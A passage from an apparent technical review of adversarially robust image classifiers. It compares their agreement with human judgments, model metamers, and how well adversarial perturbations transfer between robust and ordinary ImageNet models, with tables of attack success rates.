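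A classifier's agreement with people was at least 13 points higher when it was not one of the two targets, which suggests that many errors are peculiar to one model. The 17 models also share some errors. A participant matched the majority choice about 88% of the time, which implies, by a rough calculation, that the models matched it about 73% of the time. If the models' errors were unrelated, two models would agree on about 61% of the pictures (0.73² + 0.27²), but they agreed on 67.2%.

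More robust models did not agree with people more often. Across the 17 models, agreement did not correlate significantly with accuracy under 100-step PGD, clean accuracy or number of parameters. With only 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate one. However, ResNet-101, the least robust of the original four, agreed with people significantly more often than Swin-L, the most robust, when each was scored on the pictures that had not targeted it.

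All 21 models were trained or tested for the same threat model, L∞ perturbations of 4/255. Models trained with an L2 budget might do better, since Gaziv and colleagues found that targeted perturbations from such networks were much more effective at changing what people saw. The study included no ordinary classifiers, so it cannot show how much robust training improves agreement with people, though Golan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results suggest that it helps.

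The two-way choice also simplified the task. A participant who saw neither a lion nor a race car still had to pick one, and the 17 models' answers were limited to the same two classes, even if a model gave its highest probability to a third. With only eight classes, the experiment did not cover the fine distinctions in ImageNet, such as those between dog breeds. The generator was designed to mix the two target classes, so its images may not resemble photographs or the images an attacker would make by altering one.

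### Images that a model cannot tell apart

Adversarial examples expose a model that reacts to changes people ignore. A model can also ignore changes that matter to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested for this second fault. In human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to a person, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same colour. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity in a network as some photograph does. The researchers made them in four steps:

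1. Show the network a photograph and record the activity at one stage.
2. Start a second image from random noise.
3. Adjust its pixels by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same activity at that stage.
4. Check that the network gives both images the same label, then ask people to classify the new image into one of 16 categories.

If a network ignored only what people ignore, people would recognise its metamer as the same kind of object as the original. For ordinary networks, people's recognition fell nearly to chance at the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. Networks that learned without labels had the same problem. Training on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not solve it.

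Metamers from adversarially trained networks were significantly easier to recognise, though still harder than photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (rank correlation 0.31, p = 0.099). Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but the one that filtered out fine detail before shrinking its internal maps had much more recognisable metamers than the one that used VOneNet's simulated visual cortex.

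This result, from a different kind of image and a wider range of models, is consistent with Reznik and colleagues' finding that robust accuracy does not predict agreement with people. Adversarial training requires a network to keep its answer when a photograph changes slightly, but not to change its answer when the image no longer shows the object. Salvatore and colleagues' samples of images that networks confidently accept also point to this gap.

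Feather and colleagues then showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers that people could not recognise, and human and network recognition rates were strongly correlated across 219 stages of the visual models. This means that the image differences a network ignores are often specific to that network. Other networks more easily recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks, which suggests that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities. Feather and colleagues argue that the peculiarities are not inevitable in a system that recognises objects, since changes to training and design can reduce them.

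### Whether attacks on one robust model fool others

Controversial images emphasize the differences between models, because the search selects for disagreement. Transfer attacks provide evidence of weaknesses that models share. An attacker computes a perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and applies it unchanged to another. If failures were entirely specific to each model, the perturbation would rarely work on the second.

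Yet Awad and colleagues' perturbations, of up to 16/255, transferred well between robust models. Without an attack, the robust targets labelled about 64% of the same images correctly. The table also shows the perturbations' average results against ordinary targets.

| Attack computed on | Accuracy of robust targets (%) | Accuracy of ordinary targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust networks | 13.2 | 26.6 |
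| Ordinary networks | 48.1 | 32.9 |

Awad and colleagues attribute the result to the features the networks use. In their ostrich example, a robust network relied on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied more on feather texture and patches of background. If so, attacks on robust networks would damage features that many models use. Attacks also worked better when the surrogate and target had similar designs. Robust convolutional targets kept 9% accuracy when the surrogate was convolutional, but about 24% when it was a small vision transformer.

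The 16/255 budget was very large for these networks, which had been trained at only 2/255. A direct attack at 5/255 was enough to reduce the robust targets' accuracy to between 6% and 13%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* warns that an untargeted attack at 16/255 may succeed just by damaging the picture, which would lower many models' accuracy even if they shared no specific weakness.

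The same paper repeated the test at 4/255 with four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and 500 images that every model in the comparison had labelled correctly. The table shows how often ten-step PGD succeeded. Where the surrogate and target are the same model, the attack is direct.

| Attack computed on | ResNet-50 (%) | ConvNeXt-B (%) | ViT-B (%) | Swin-B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
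| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8 | 14.2 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| ViT-B | 7.4 | 1.6 | 42.0 | 5.4 |
| Swin-B | 7.0 | 2.2 | 13.6 | 32.4 |

Attacks transferred between robust models succeeded 5.8% of the time on average. They worked about a tenth to a third as often as direct attacks on the same target. Attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the robust ResNet-50 on only 0.4% of images. Robust models therefore share some weaknesses that ordinary models lack, but most successful perturbations at this budget work only on the model they were designed for.

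*RobustBlack* reports a similar pattern for a wider set of attacks with a budget of 4/255. Using robust surrogates instead of ordinary ones raised the success rate against robust targets by about 6 percentage points on average. One attack's success rate on Swin-L rose from 0.5% to 8.2%, while AutoAttack, which has direct access to the model, succeeded on about 26% of images. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, robust surrogates lowered the success rate by 35 points on average. Awad and colleagues found that robust surrogates also worked better against ordinary targets, so that result may depend on their large budget or the choice of models.

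The low transfer rates at 4/255 seem to conflict with the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment, in which adversarial examples that fooled one robust model usually fooled the others. But that experiment used a larger budget, 8/255, and its models were copies of the same small network trained with different versions of adversarial training. A developer may therefore be able to find many of a robust model's failures in advance by attacking a close copy, but attacking a robust model with a different architecture is much less reliable.
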